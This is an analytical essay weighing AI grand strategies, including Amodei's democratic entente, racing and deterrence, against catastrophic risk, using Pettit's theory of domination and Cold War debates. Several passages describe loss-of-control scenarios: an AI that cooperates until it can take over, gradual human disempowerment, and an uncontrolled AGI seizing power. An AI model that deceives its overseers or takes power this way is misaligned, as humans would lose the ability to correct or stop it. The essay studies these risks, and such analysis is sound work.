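# How AI grand strategies weigh domination against catastrophic risk

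## What are the strategies, and what is domination?

An AI grand strategy is a plan for how states should act if AI becomes powerful enough to determine which of them can overpower the others. Since 2023, company heads, former laboratory researchers, security specialists and campaigners have published several. All of them address the possibility that the first owner of a sufficiently advanced AI could defeat every rival. One side might try to build it first, several powers might hold each other in check, or governments might agree that nobody builds it. None of these options is safe. If one side wins the race, everyone else is at its mercy. A balance of power leaves hostile states facing each other with unfamiliar weapons, and a halt needs somebody strong enough to enforce it.

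### What the first owner might gain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match capable people at most mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses experts' public statements to reconstruct the "dominance doctrine", the argument that a lead in AI would bring domination. In this argument, AI systems first take over the work of AI research. Progress then depends on having the best systems, so the gap between the leader and everyone else can only widen, and a small head start becomes one that nobody can close. The leader then turns its systems to military work, including missile defences that stop a retaliatory strike,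 cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear forces, and swarms of drones. Finally, able to strike cheaply and at little risk, it forces every other AI programme to shut down. The survey is not quite neutral, since one of its four authors, Andrea Miotti, also co-wrote a proposal for a halt.

Many people doubt the argument. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead. If the doubters are right, the choice between strategies is much less urgent, but some urgency remains. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state that merely fears a disabling first strike may be quick to launch its own weapons in a crisis.

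If anyone gained and kept a decisive advantage, the result would be a unipolar outcome, in which one state or coalition holds the decisive power. In a multipolar outcome, several states or coalitions hold it in balance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" is narrower than "unipolar" and means a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order that can block any threat to its own supremacy.

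All of this assumes that the owner of a superintelligence stays in control of it. Loss of control means that humans become unable to correct or stop AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. It could happen suddenly, if a system cooperates until it is strong enough to take over, or slowly, as people hand over economic and political functions until they can no longer take them back. Rendall and colleagues therefore count three risks in a race: a competitor may be overtaken by a rival, the race may set off a war, and everyone may lose control of the AI.

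When comparing strategies, war or loss of control counts as a catastrophe if it kills or permanently disempowers much or all of humanity. Being overtaken is a different kind of loss, because the people on the losing side may live, and even live well, under somebody else's power. Some people suffer this loss whichever side wins.

### The documents

- November 2023: Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, in "My techno-optimism". Developers should favour technologies that strengthen defence and keep power dispersed.
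- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, in "Situational Awareness". The United States should reach superintelligence first, through a government project, and then offer its rivals a settlement.
- October 2024: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead and offer the benefits to countries that support it.
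- October 2024 and 2025: the campaigners behind "A Narrow Path", and then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. States should agree to halt work towards superintelligence.
- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in "Superintelligence Strategy". States should deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, a scheme the three call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

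Amodei's plan is called "entente". Tegmark attacks the idea in *The AGI Entente Delusion* and reports that some people in the same circles privately call it "hegemony".

These documents now read as policy because events have moved closer to what they assumed. By November 2026, according to the evaluator METR, public AI models could, about half the time, finish software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in January that AI was already doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including the company's own AI. In September, President Trump declared, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

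### The kind master

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, gives the fullest explanation of what would be wrong with living under a winner who behaved well. He revived an idea of freedom from the Roman republic. Philosophers call this tradition republicanism, which is unrelated to the American Republican Party.

The standard republican example of domination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* tells it, is a master who mostly leaves his slaves alone, though the law lets him whip them whenever he likes. Republicans think that defining freedom as the absence of interference gets slavery wrong, because these slaves do as they please only while the master permits it, and he may stop at any time. Under that definition, the slaves have a good deal of freedom, and a slave who learns to read the master's moods and stay on his good side gains more.

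In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines dominating a choice as having the power to interfere with another agent's choice at will, or more or less at will, even if that power is never used. An agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it with something worse (typically the same act plus a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak at election time. The employer still dominates the worker's choice, because the worker can speak only with the employer's permission.

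"At will" means unchecked, which is a matter of fact and does not imply injustice. A strategist who trusts the favoured side to rule fairly has given a reason to expect good treatment, but has not shown that the side would lack the power to treat people badly.

For Pettit, a person is dominated only when someone has power over their basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and managing their own affairs. The test is whether people can look each other in the eye without the other's power giving them reason for fear or deference. Domination also comes in degrees, so a law that limits what a master may do makes the slave less dominated even while slavery lasts.

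### What domination is not

The kind master dominates without interfering, but it is also possible to interfere without dominating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a story from Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses to return it that evening, he interferes with her choice, but on her instructions, so he is not her master. Republicans hope that a state controlled by its citizens can interfere with them in roughly the same way, without dominating them.

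Inequality is also distinct from domination. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that subordination, or ranking as someone's inferior, is a deeper evil than domination. It can come from having less power over third parties or less standing in other people's eyes. Pettit replies that domination and subordination are distinct wrongs. For example, one country may be far richer and more admired than another without being able to interfere with it at will.

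Subordination and domination differ in a second way that matters for AI. The parties must notice subordination for it to exist, but people can be dominated without ever noticing, as long as the agent that holds the power knows that it does. Rendall and colleagues describe a case that fits, in which a state enters a confrontation unaware that its rival's hackers have already compromised its systems. That state may feel like its rival's equal even though it is not.

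The definition also excludes mere influence. An honest argument doesn't remove or misrepresent any of a country's options, and neither does an offer that the country can refuse without being worse off. But influence can easily become interference, which includes deception, manipulation, and threats to withhold important recognition or help from a state that doesn't choose as the threatener wants.

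### From persons to states

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends the account to whole peoples. A people can be dominated from within by a state it does not control. A benevolent colonial government may protect its subjects well from one another and still dominate them all, since nothing forces it to keep protecting them. A people that controls its own state can still be dominated from outside by a stronger state, a multinational corporation or an international agency. This domination can work through invasion, sanctions or exclusion from international agreements.

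A people's "sovereign liberties" cover only choices that every people could enjoy at once, just as a person's basic liberties exclude the liberty to injure others. Stopping a state from invading its neighbours therefore does not, by itself, dominate it. Pettit suggests a straight-talk test in place of the eye-to-eye test. Representatives of different countries should be able to deal plainly with one another, without any of them being forced to plead or entitled to command.

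A decisive advantage would come very close to a limit case Pettit describes, in which one agent can interfere with another without penalty, difficulty or opposition. Today no great power can interfere at will with another's vital choices, because a nuclear-armed rival can retaliate. A decisive advantage would remove that threat. Some powers already dominate weaker neighbours to a degree, but a power with a decisive advantage would dominate all the others about as completely as Pettit's definition allows.

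Pettit thinks that dominating a state is bad because of what it does to the citizens, not because dominating a corporate body is bad in itself. If outsiders can dictate to a government, its citizens no longer control it, and the outsiders gain power over the citizens' lives through it. Autocracies are an awkward case for this view, because their citizens do not control the government to begin with. On Pettit's view, only a state that represents its people has a valid claim against outside domination. The article *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes this, arguing that dominating any state also dominates its people in their most basic power, that of deciding how to constitute themselves politically.

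The dispute matters a great deal for plans to get ahead of China. If Pettit is right, Beijing has no standing to complain of a democratic coalition's power over it. But his definition of domination applies to each person individually, so it would still cover more than a billion Chinese citizens, who would live under the coalition's power as well as their own government's and have no vote in the coalition.

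A superintelligence that escaped control might also count as a dominating agent, because Pettit considers a system an agent if it reliably pursues goals, guided by its picture of its surroundings. Classifying loss of control only as a catastrophe, not as domination, avoids counting the same harm twice.

### Why a promise does not end it

In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax that had enraged the American colonists, but declared in a companion act that it had the right to tax them as it wished. In Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit treats the two acts as a textbook example of a boss who is kind but still in charge. The colonists saw it the same way, and a saying of the time was that a government able to take one penny from them could also take their last.

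A promise, like the repeal, tells the weaker party what the stronger one currently intends but leaves the stronger one free to change its mind. Pettit contrasts domination with subordination. A powerful party can end someone's subordination by declining to use or endorse its power, but domination ends only if that party loses some of its power or the other side stops depending on it. A treaty that others can enforce is more than a promise because they can penalize interference, but nobody outside could enforce a treaty against the holder of a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement, for instance, includes a guarantee of non-interference in rivals' affairs. Such a guarantee might make abuse much less likely, but it would not end the domination.

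Friendly domination is domination by the side that a strategy's author favours, and rival domination is domination by that side's adversary. The people being dominated may well prefer one to the other, as a slave would prefer a kind master to a cruel one.

Pettit also distinguishes having a master from the chance of getting one. Until someone gains a decisive advantage, other states face only the possibility of having a master, which should worry them in proportion to its probability. Once someone has that advantage, the other states have a further complaint about being subject to the holder's power, and it is just as strong even if the holder is unlikely to use that power.

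Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that this further complaint has any substance, because they think talk of non-domination is a roundabout way of talking about security against interference. If they are right, friendly domination by a reliably decent coalition would do its subjects almost no harm. Republicans answer that there are several ways to make interference unlikely, and that relying on a master's good character is different from having no master. That seems right, but it leaves open how much the difference matters.

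An arrangement can involve domination without being bad overall. Parents hold a great deal of unchecked power over small children, and few people would abolish families for that reason, though laws on children's rights improved family life by limiting that power. Non-domination is one good among several, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that republican theorists have yet to work out how to weigh it against the others.

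## How can a strategy's weight on domination be worked out?

Few AI strategists say how bad they think domination is compared with war or loss of control, but their choices give some evidence of it. Someone who pays £5 for a taxi that saves ten minutes must think those ten minutes are worth at least £5. Similarly, a strategist who accepts a higher risk of war to avoid a rival's rule must think that rule is bad enough to justify the added risk.

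### The cost of a strategy

Let a catastrophe cost 1. Friendly domination costs d_f and rival domination costs d_r, each measured as a fraction of a catastrophe. If d_r is 0.5, for example, the certainty of living under the rival is as bad as a 50% chance of catastrophe. Any other outcome costs nothing. The expected cost of a strategy is then:

> chance of catastrophe + (d_f × chance of friendly domination) + (d_r × chance of rival domination)

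The outcomes must not overlap, so a world in which one side wins and then loses control of its AI counts only as a catastrophe. A weight can exceed 1, as d_r does for someone who would rather see humanity die out than live under the rival.

If we multiply each harm by its chance, we assume that a small risk of a large harm is as bad as a larger risk of a proportionally smaller one. In *Immoral Risks*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1985) defends this assumption by imagining a dictator who offers 100 people a choice. Either he executes one of them, chosen at random, or he draws a number that gives a 1% chance of executing them all. Each person faces a 1% risk either way, so self-interest gives them little reason to prefer one option. The example fits humanity as a whole less well, because if everyone dies there are no later generations. Anyone who cares about that can treat extinction as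 a much greater harm, which makes d_f and d_r smaller by comparison.

An implied weight is how bad domination must be for a strategist's choice to make sense, given their beliefs about the risks. The break-even weight is the one at which two strategies are equally good.

### Two invented examples

The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first example, a strategist compares a multipolar world with one in which the friendly side probably wins. For simplicity, the rival has no chance of winning in either world.

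| | Catastrophe | Friendly domination | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar world | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Unipolar world | 12% | 70% | 18% |

The expected loss is 0.20 in the multipolar world and 0.12 + 0.70 × d_f in the unipolar world. The unipolar world is better only if d_f is at most 0.08/0.70, or about 0.11. A strategist with these beliefs who chooses the unipolar world must therefore think friendly domination is at most about a ninth as bad as a catastrophe, while one who chooses the multipolar world must think it is at least that bad.

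The break-even weight is very sensitive to the probabilities. It falls to about 0.04 if the risk of catastrophe in the multipolar world is 15%, and rises to about 0.26 if the risk is 30%. Two people with very different attitudes to domination could therefore choose the same strategy.

In the second example, the rival may win, and the strategist must decide whether to race.

| | Catastrophe | Friendly domination | Rival domination |
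|---|---|---|---|
| Do not race | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Race | 20% | 40% | 10% |

Racing adds 0.10 to the expected loss through catastrophe and 0.40 × d_f through friendly domination, and it subtracts 0.40 × d_r. Racing is worthwhile only if d_r is at least 0.25 + d_f. This threshold would be the same if the risk of catastrophe rose from 30% to 40%, because it depends on the 10-point increase in that risk and not on the starting level.

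The case for this race depends on the difference between the weights on rival domination (d_r) and friendly domination (d_f). To justify racing, even a strategist who sees no harm in friendly domination must think rival domination is at least a quarter as bad as a catastrophe. If d_f is 0.11, d_r must be at least 0.36. A strategist who thinks domination is equally bad whoever dominates cannot justify the race, because it mostly changes who dominates and makes catastrophe more likely.

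### What a choice leaves open

A choice only puts a bound on the weight, just as the taxi passenger who pays £5 might have been willing to pay £50. If the strategist in the second example also said that racing would stop being worthwhile once it added more than 20 points to the risk of catastrophe, the difference between d_r and d_f would have to be exactly 0.5. Strategists rarely name such a threshold, though the physicist Arthur Compton did so for the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

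The bound also depends on which options the author compared. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) argues that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons than to keep its existing policy, but leaves open whether a small arsenal, designed only to deter a nuclear attack, would be better than either option.

A more serious difficulty is that a reader cannot separate an author's beliefs from their values if the author states neither. A strategist may recommend a unipolar world either because a balance of power looks extremely dangerous or because friendly domination looks harmless. If the author gives probabilities, a reader can work out a bound on the weight, but those probabilities may reflect what the author wants. McMahan observed that opponents of nuclear weapons tended to play down the Soviet threat, while supporters tended to insist that people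 could survive a nuclear war.

Beliefs also affect the weights. How bad life under a friendly power would be depends partly on how likely that power is to abuse its position and how long it would keep it. A strategist with a low d_f may care little about domination as such, or care a great deal but trust Washington to behave well.

Some authors think their preferred strategy is best on every count. A strategy that makes catastrophe, friendly domination and rival domination all less likely has the lowest expected cost whatever the weights are, so choosing it reveals nothing about them. A Cold War judgement by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, quoted in the pamphlet *Communism or Nuclear War*, reveals only slightly more. He thought that destruction by accident or misjudgement, if the West kept relying on nuclear weapons, was more likely than Russian conquest if it abandoned them.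 If abandoning them would have removed the risk of destruction, anyone who agreed with him and thought conquest no worse than destruction should have favoured doing so, whether their d_r was 0.01 or 1.

The formula also leaves out the benefits of advanced AI. An author who expects it to cure diseases may accept more risk of every kind to get it sooner, and a reader who ignores this would misjudge the author's attitude to domination.

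Finally, some people treat non-domination as a constraint that they will not trade against anything else. They may think it wrong to acquire unchecked power over another people, however much safer that would make the world. A very high d_f would misdescribe their view, because someone with that weight would dominate one country to prevent the domination of two others, and they would refuse to.

### Russell and Hook

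During the Cold War, people argued publicly for years about whether Soviet rule or nuclear war would be worse, and many reduced the argument to the slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red". In 1958 two philosophers debated the question in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Sidney Hook, an American anti-communist, began in April with "Foreign Policy for Survival". In July Bertrand Russell, who had helped to found Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, replied with "Freedom to Survive", and Hook answered with "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

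Russell held that year that if the only alternatives left were Communist domination and human extinction, domination would be the lesser evil, so his d_r in the formula was below 1. According to *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Hook thought Russian rule over the world so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to end. If that account is correct, Hook's d_r was above 1.

Russell replied that nobody knows the future, and that it may turn out far better than the past as long as people survive. His example was Genghis Khan's horrible rule, which was soon followed by Kublai Khan's admirable one. Russell admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples pointing the other way, and that the appeal to hope was not a logical argument.

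Russell (1961) argued in *Has Man a Future?* that extinction would be worse than tyranny, because past tyrannies had all eventually reformed or fallen, whereas extinction would be permanent. He applied this argument both to communists who preferred extinction to capitalism and to anti-communists who preferred it to communism. He also argued that a nuclear war would not save anyone's freedom, since he expected the survivors, at best, to live under harsh governments that rationed every necessity.

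Russell also asked who was entitled to make the choice. People in neutral countries such as India had not agreed to die in a quarrel between Washington and Moscow. In a 1959 passage quoted in Phelan's *Distinguished Dissenter*, Russell concedes that abstract argument can hardly refute the view that having no world at all is better than having a communist one. But he says those who hold this view should question their right to impose it by killing everyone who disagrees. McMahan later added that people who preferred death to Soviet rule could still have chosen death under Soviet rule, while a nuclear war would have killed people who wanted to live.

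The question of consent also applies to AI, since people in countries without advanced AI would share the risks of a race. Lackey calculated in 1985 that the countries practising nuclear deterrence contained only a third of the world's population. The other two thirds bore part of the risk and could not impose a similar risk in return. A strategy's expected harm does not show whether the people who would bear that harm have agreed to it.

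Hook later described his position more carefully than Russell had. In *The Cold War and the West*, a 1962 magazine symposium, Hook called it absurd to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. He argued that the balance of terror might last until both sides disarmed under supervision, and that if the West disarmed alone it might end up "both Red and Dead". He expected Western strength to prevent an all-out war, and doubted that a war would kill everyone. Given those beliefs, staying armed made both war and Soviet rule less likely, so his support for it does not imply any particular d_r.

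Hook rejected the idea that survival is worth any moral sacrifice. He argued that if fear of nuclear war justified giving in to Moscow, people who had died resisting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight evils that others would now accept. This comes close to treating freedom from tyranny as something nobody may trade away. Irving Howe, another contributor to the symposium, dismissed both slogans and thought it pointless to choose between them in advance while other courses of action remained.

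Hook's best answer to Russell was that Soviet rule might never end. Resistance movements under Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still fighting, but a communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that refused to hand over its resistance fighters. The argument is stronger for AI, because the holder of a decisive advantage could by definition overpower every rival. Russell's examples of tyrannies that fell would then offer much less comfort. His example of Genghis Khan's dynasty would still offer some, because it improved under Genghis's grandson Kublai without being overthrown. But a strategist who expects domination to be permanent should give it much more weight than the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament did. According to the 1958 editorial *Quick and the Dead*, the campaign asked the West to risk only "temporary dominance"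 by the Soviet Union.

### Why Russell changed sides

Russell had once recommended almost the opposite policy. Lackey (1984) recounts in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* that in October 1945 he preferred "all the chaos of war" with atomic bombs to worldwide rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. For the next three years, Russell repeatedly called for the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

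Russell (1959), in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, denied that his two recommendations were inconsistent. He said his aim had always been to prevent a war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster, and that only the circumstances had changed. Lackey reconstructs Russell's earlier reasoning similarly, as the view that a short war while only one side had atomic bombs would be less bad than a far larger war later, when both had them. A reader who looked only at the two recommendations might instead conclude that Russell had come to mind domination less.

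The size of the catastrophe had changed too. A war in 1945 would have been much less bad than a war between two sides with hydrogen bombs, so a person could think domination worse than the first war and better than the second without changing their mind about domination. The same problem arises with AI, because one author may have a great-power war in mind and another human extinction. Weights measured against different catastrophes are not directly comparable.

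Russell's early policy also depended on a false belief, because he badly overestimated how decisive the American nuclear lead was. The United States had only two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of its strategic bombers failed to take off. Lackey thinks a preventive war in 1948 would have massacred innocent Russians and left the Red Army in control of Western Europe, the sort of outcome Russell wanted to avoid. An AI strategist could also overestimate how decisive a lead is.

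### Choosing when nobody knows the odds

Nobody could confidently calculate the chance of nuclear war, and the same is true of the risks from superintelligence. One response is to work out how likely each outcome would have to be for one strategy to be better than another. In a 1982 article that he later summarized, Lackey estimated that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a Soviet attack on a disarmed United States. Judged by lives alone, deterrence was therefore better than disarmament only if a one-sided attack after disarmament was more than fifteen times as likely as nuclear war under deterrence. Lackey did not believe the difference was that large.

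This test is attractive because it requires only a rough judgement about a ratio. As an invented example, suppose a disarmed United States would face a 30% chance of attack. Deterrence would then have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 2%. The test as stated leaves out domination, although Lackey considered nuclear blackmail elsewhere. Even a modest weight on domination can change the answer. If there were a separate 30% chance that the Soviet Union would dominate the United States without attacking it, and this was a tenth as bad as a two-sided war, the limit would rise from 2% to 5%.

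The period over which the risks accumulate also matters. Russell pointed out that an accidental nuclear war was improbable in any given month but close to certain if the Cold War went on long enough. A 1% annual risk of war comes to about 40% over fifty years. A fair comparison between an AI race that lasts five years and a balance of power that lasts fifty must count the risks of both over the same period, including whatever follows the race.

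McMahan used even less numerical information. Disarmament is better than deterrence if nuclear war is much worse than Soviet domination and disarmament would not raise the chance of domination by much more than it lowered the chance of war. The worse war is than domination, the larger the increase in the risk of domination that is worth accepting. McMahan thought war was far worse, mainly because it might prevent future generations from existing.

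Gregory Kavka, another philosopher, reached a different conclusion. *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* examines how a threat to retaliate can look evil, because carrying it out would be wrong, and yet prevent serious crimes without harming anyone. Kavka also asked how a superpower should choose between deterrence, which carries a smaller risk of a worse disaster (nuclear war), and disarmament, which carries a larger risk of a lesser one (domination). Calculating the expected harm of each option requires reliable numbers, which nobody had. Another standard rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because war is worse than domination, a superpower following this rule would have to disarm however remote the risk of war.

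Kavka therefore proposed a third rule. When the possible disasters are all terrible and people can rank their probabilities but not measure them, they should choose the option least likely to lead to disaster. Kavka thought Soviet domination was more likely after disarmament than nuclear war was under deterrence, so he concluded that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds.

Minimizing the total chance of disaster still involves a weight, because it gives the same answer as the cost formula with every disaster's cost set to 1. Equal costs are reasonable if the disasters are about equally bad, but not if domination is only a hundredth as bad as a catastrophe.

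In the second invented example, the strategist decides whether to race. Maximin gives no guidance, because a catastrophe is possible either way. The answer under Kavka's rule depends on which outcomes count as disasters. If only catastrophe and rival domination count, the strategist should race, since racing cuts their combined chance from 60% to 30%. But if friendly domination is a disaster too, racing raises the total from 60% to 70%, and the strategist should stay out of the race.

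## What does the democratic entente accept in order to win?

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the diseases and poverty that AI might end, with only a few paragraphs on the entente strategy. He expects AI to improve health almost by default, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace, and he fears it will make propaganda and surveillance much easier. He therefore wants democracies to have the advantage when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world.

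### From the supply chain to an "eternal 1991"

The plan has six steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply of AI chips and of the equipment that makes them.
2. It scales up its AI as quickly as it can.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses AI to gain robust military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy.
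6. It isolates its worst adversaries until they are better off accepting the same bargain. They stop competing with the democracies, and in return they get all the benefits and avoid having to fight a stronger enemy.

Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He takes the name "entente strategy" from the title of a then-unpublished paper from the American research organization RAND that sets out roughly the same plan.

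If the strategy works, the democracies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei calls the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. The United States had no equal in 1991, but Moscow still had thousands of nuclear warheads, so Washington could not interfere with it at will. A coalition in that position would dominate its adversaries only partly. But adversaries who stop competing because they dare not fight sound much weaker than Russia was in 1991. Amodei doesn't say whether AI would let the coalition overcome their nuclear weapons, so it's unclear whether he wants a decisive advantage or something less.

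Amodei also hopes that democracy would spread inside the autocracies. The coalition could provide information and AI services that their governments could not block, including an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes of using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", The Decoder reports.

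### Two worlds, one of them unstable

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched leading American models at lower cost, which raised doubts about American controls on chip exports. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the controls had become more important. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion, and had probably smuggled some of them. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

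Amodei concluded that the controls would determine whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar. If China cannot get millions of chips, the world will be unipolar, at least for a while, because only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful AI. They might then use it to build still better AI and make their lead last. If China does get the chips, the world will be bipolar, but Amodei doubts it would stay balanced. Even if the two countries' AI were equally good, he thinks China could direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything.

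Amodei's preference for the unipolar world is weak evidence of what he thinks of friendly domination, because he is mostly comparing it with rival domination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bipolar world has a 60% chance of ending in Chinese domination, a unipolar world has a 90% chance of ending in friendly domination, and catastrophe is equally likely in both. The unipolar world is then better if friendly domination is less than two thirds as bad as Chinese domination. If the bipolar world had only a 10% chance of ending in Chinese domination, friendly domination would have to be less than a ninth as bad. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a forecast about Chinese industry and military spending, and a reader who rejects that forecast could share all of Amodei's values and still prefer the bipolar world.

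He leaves out other possibilities as well as a lasting balance. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if forced to, but objects that these "aren't really the only choices available to us".

### What the weights might be

Amodei writes that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate". This suggests a high d_r, the weight on rival domination, but the phrase does not reflect d_r alone. He worries both that authoritarian states might overpower democracies and that they might abuse their own people, and the abuse could happen even if no state dominated any other.

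He doesn't say how bad friendly domination would be, and in this passage he gives no probability for war or loss of control. That doesn't mean he thinks these risks are negligible, since the essay describes what could happen if everything goes right, and he introduces the passage by supposing that AI has already reduced disease and poverty. But scaling quickly and threatening rivals with superior force affects the chance of things going wrong, and the passage doesn't address this.

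The gap makes a large difference to any estimate. Suppose the entente lowers the chance of Chinese domination by 50 percentage points, and friendly domination does no harm. If racing adds 5 points to the chance of catastrophe, the plan makes sense for anyone whose d_r is at least 0.1. If it adds 25 points, d_r must be at least 0.5. If friendly domination is instead a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, and the plan has a 60% chance of producing it, both thresholds rise by 0.12. The passage is compatible with all of these figures.

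Amodei does care about people's freedom to refuse. He asks how to persuade poor countries' governments, while respecting self-determination, to adopt AI advisers that could help their economies grow faster. He also writes that he doesn't think it is ethical to coerce people who reject the benefits of AI, and suggests explaining the science to them instead. He never applies either concern to the governments that the coalition isolates. Both concerns are objections to interference, so a coalition could respect them fully and still hold power over everyone else, like the master in the republican example who never uses his whip.

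### Does the carrot leave a country dominated?

On Pettit's account, an offer to a country is not interference if the country can refuse it without ending up worse off. Offering a new malaria vaccine in exchange for a vote at the United Nations might pass this test, at least at first, because refusing would leave the country no worse off than before.

Chips are different because a country that could have bought them on the open market loses that option if the coalition denies them to everyone outside it. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. He wants membership to become more attractive over time and staying outside to become less so, and he wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. If the coalition deliberately makes refusal worse, it penalizes one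 of the country's options, which Pettit counts as interference.

Accepting the offer also creates dependence. A country whose hospitals, ministries and air defences run on the coalition's AI would be in serious trouble if the supply stopped. If the coalition could cut off the supply at will, it would dominate the country, however generously it behaved. Amodei writes that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which would protect it from direct rule. But he does not describe any court or voting procedure that a member could use if the others cut it off. A binding right to continued supply would protect members' freedom better than a promise to respect their sovereignty.

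Some conditions of membership reduce domination, though. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for their citizens' liberties, which would leave governments with less unchecked power over their own people. Those people might well think the exchange worthwhile. The demand that members support the coalition's foreign policy offers no such protection.

In a footnote to the essay about DeepSeek, Amodei says the aim is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them AI's benefits for science, medicine and quality of life. "Everyone should be able to benefit", he writes. This is hard to reconcile with offering those benefits in exchange for support, because countries would receive them whether or not they supported the coalition. It is also hard to reconcile with the chip controls, since the same chips can be used for drug discovery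 or weapons research. The coalition could resolve the second problem by running the AI itself and sending China the medicines, which would improve health in China but make it dependent on the coalition for that care.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group works on AI safety, thinks the entente would lead to the overthrow of the governments it is supposed to protect. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that if the West scales quickly to win, China will almost certainly do the same, and both sides will cut corners on safety.

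Most of the argument rests on a prediction that somebody will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark pointed out in 2024 that forecasts of AGI had moved from decades away to a few years away, while control had turned out to be harder than many researchers expected. Companies mostly trained their models not to say harmful things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely started.

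Tegmark expects an uncontrolled AGI to take over, as Alan Turing predicted of thinking machines in 1951. He notes that Amodei also takes this danger seriously, and that they differ mainly because Amodei expects his own side to keep control. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but in what Tegmark calls a suicide race, both sides lose as soon as either one builds AGI. He expects the entente to end in an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother.

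In the cost formula, this turns most of the chance of friendly domination into a chance of catastrophe. Suppose staying out of the race means a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance of Chinese domination, while racing eliminates the risk of Chinese domination but leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. Even if friendly domination is harmless, racing is worthwhile only if d_r is at least 1.4, which means preferring the end of humanity to rule by Beijing. Hook may have held that view about Moscow, but few people would accept it as a basis for policy.

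Several people who replied to Tegmark's essay thought he had assumed too much about China. If China will build AGI whatever the West does, and nobody can control AGI, the West cannot save itself by staying out. Suppose catastrophe is 70% likely if China races alone and 80% likely if both race, and that when China races alone, it dominates everyone in the remaining 30% of cases. If Western racing eliminates Chinese domination, as before, it adds 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk and removes 30 points of domination risk, so racing now requires a d_r of only a third. Tegmark answered that China would hold back out of self-interest, because no government wants to be overthrown by a machine. One critic replied that a government may accept some risk of this if it thinks the alternative is conquest, and that either country could regulate its companies while secretly building AGI for its army.

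Others doubted that control was so far off. One, who had published plans for aligning agents built from language models, thought the race was "not clearly a suicide race". Tegmark objected that another such proposal lacked the kind of numerical risk limit that regulators require for aircraft and nuclear reactors. His critics thought AGI could not meet this standard, and some thought a well-argued safety case would be enough.

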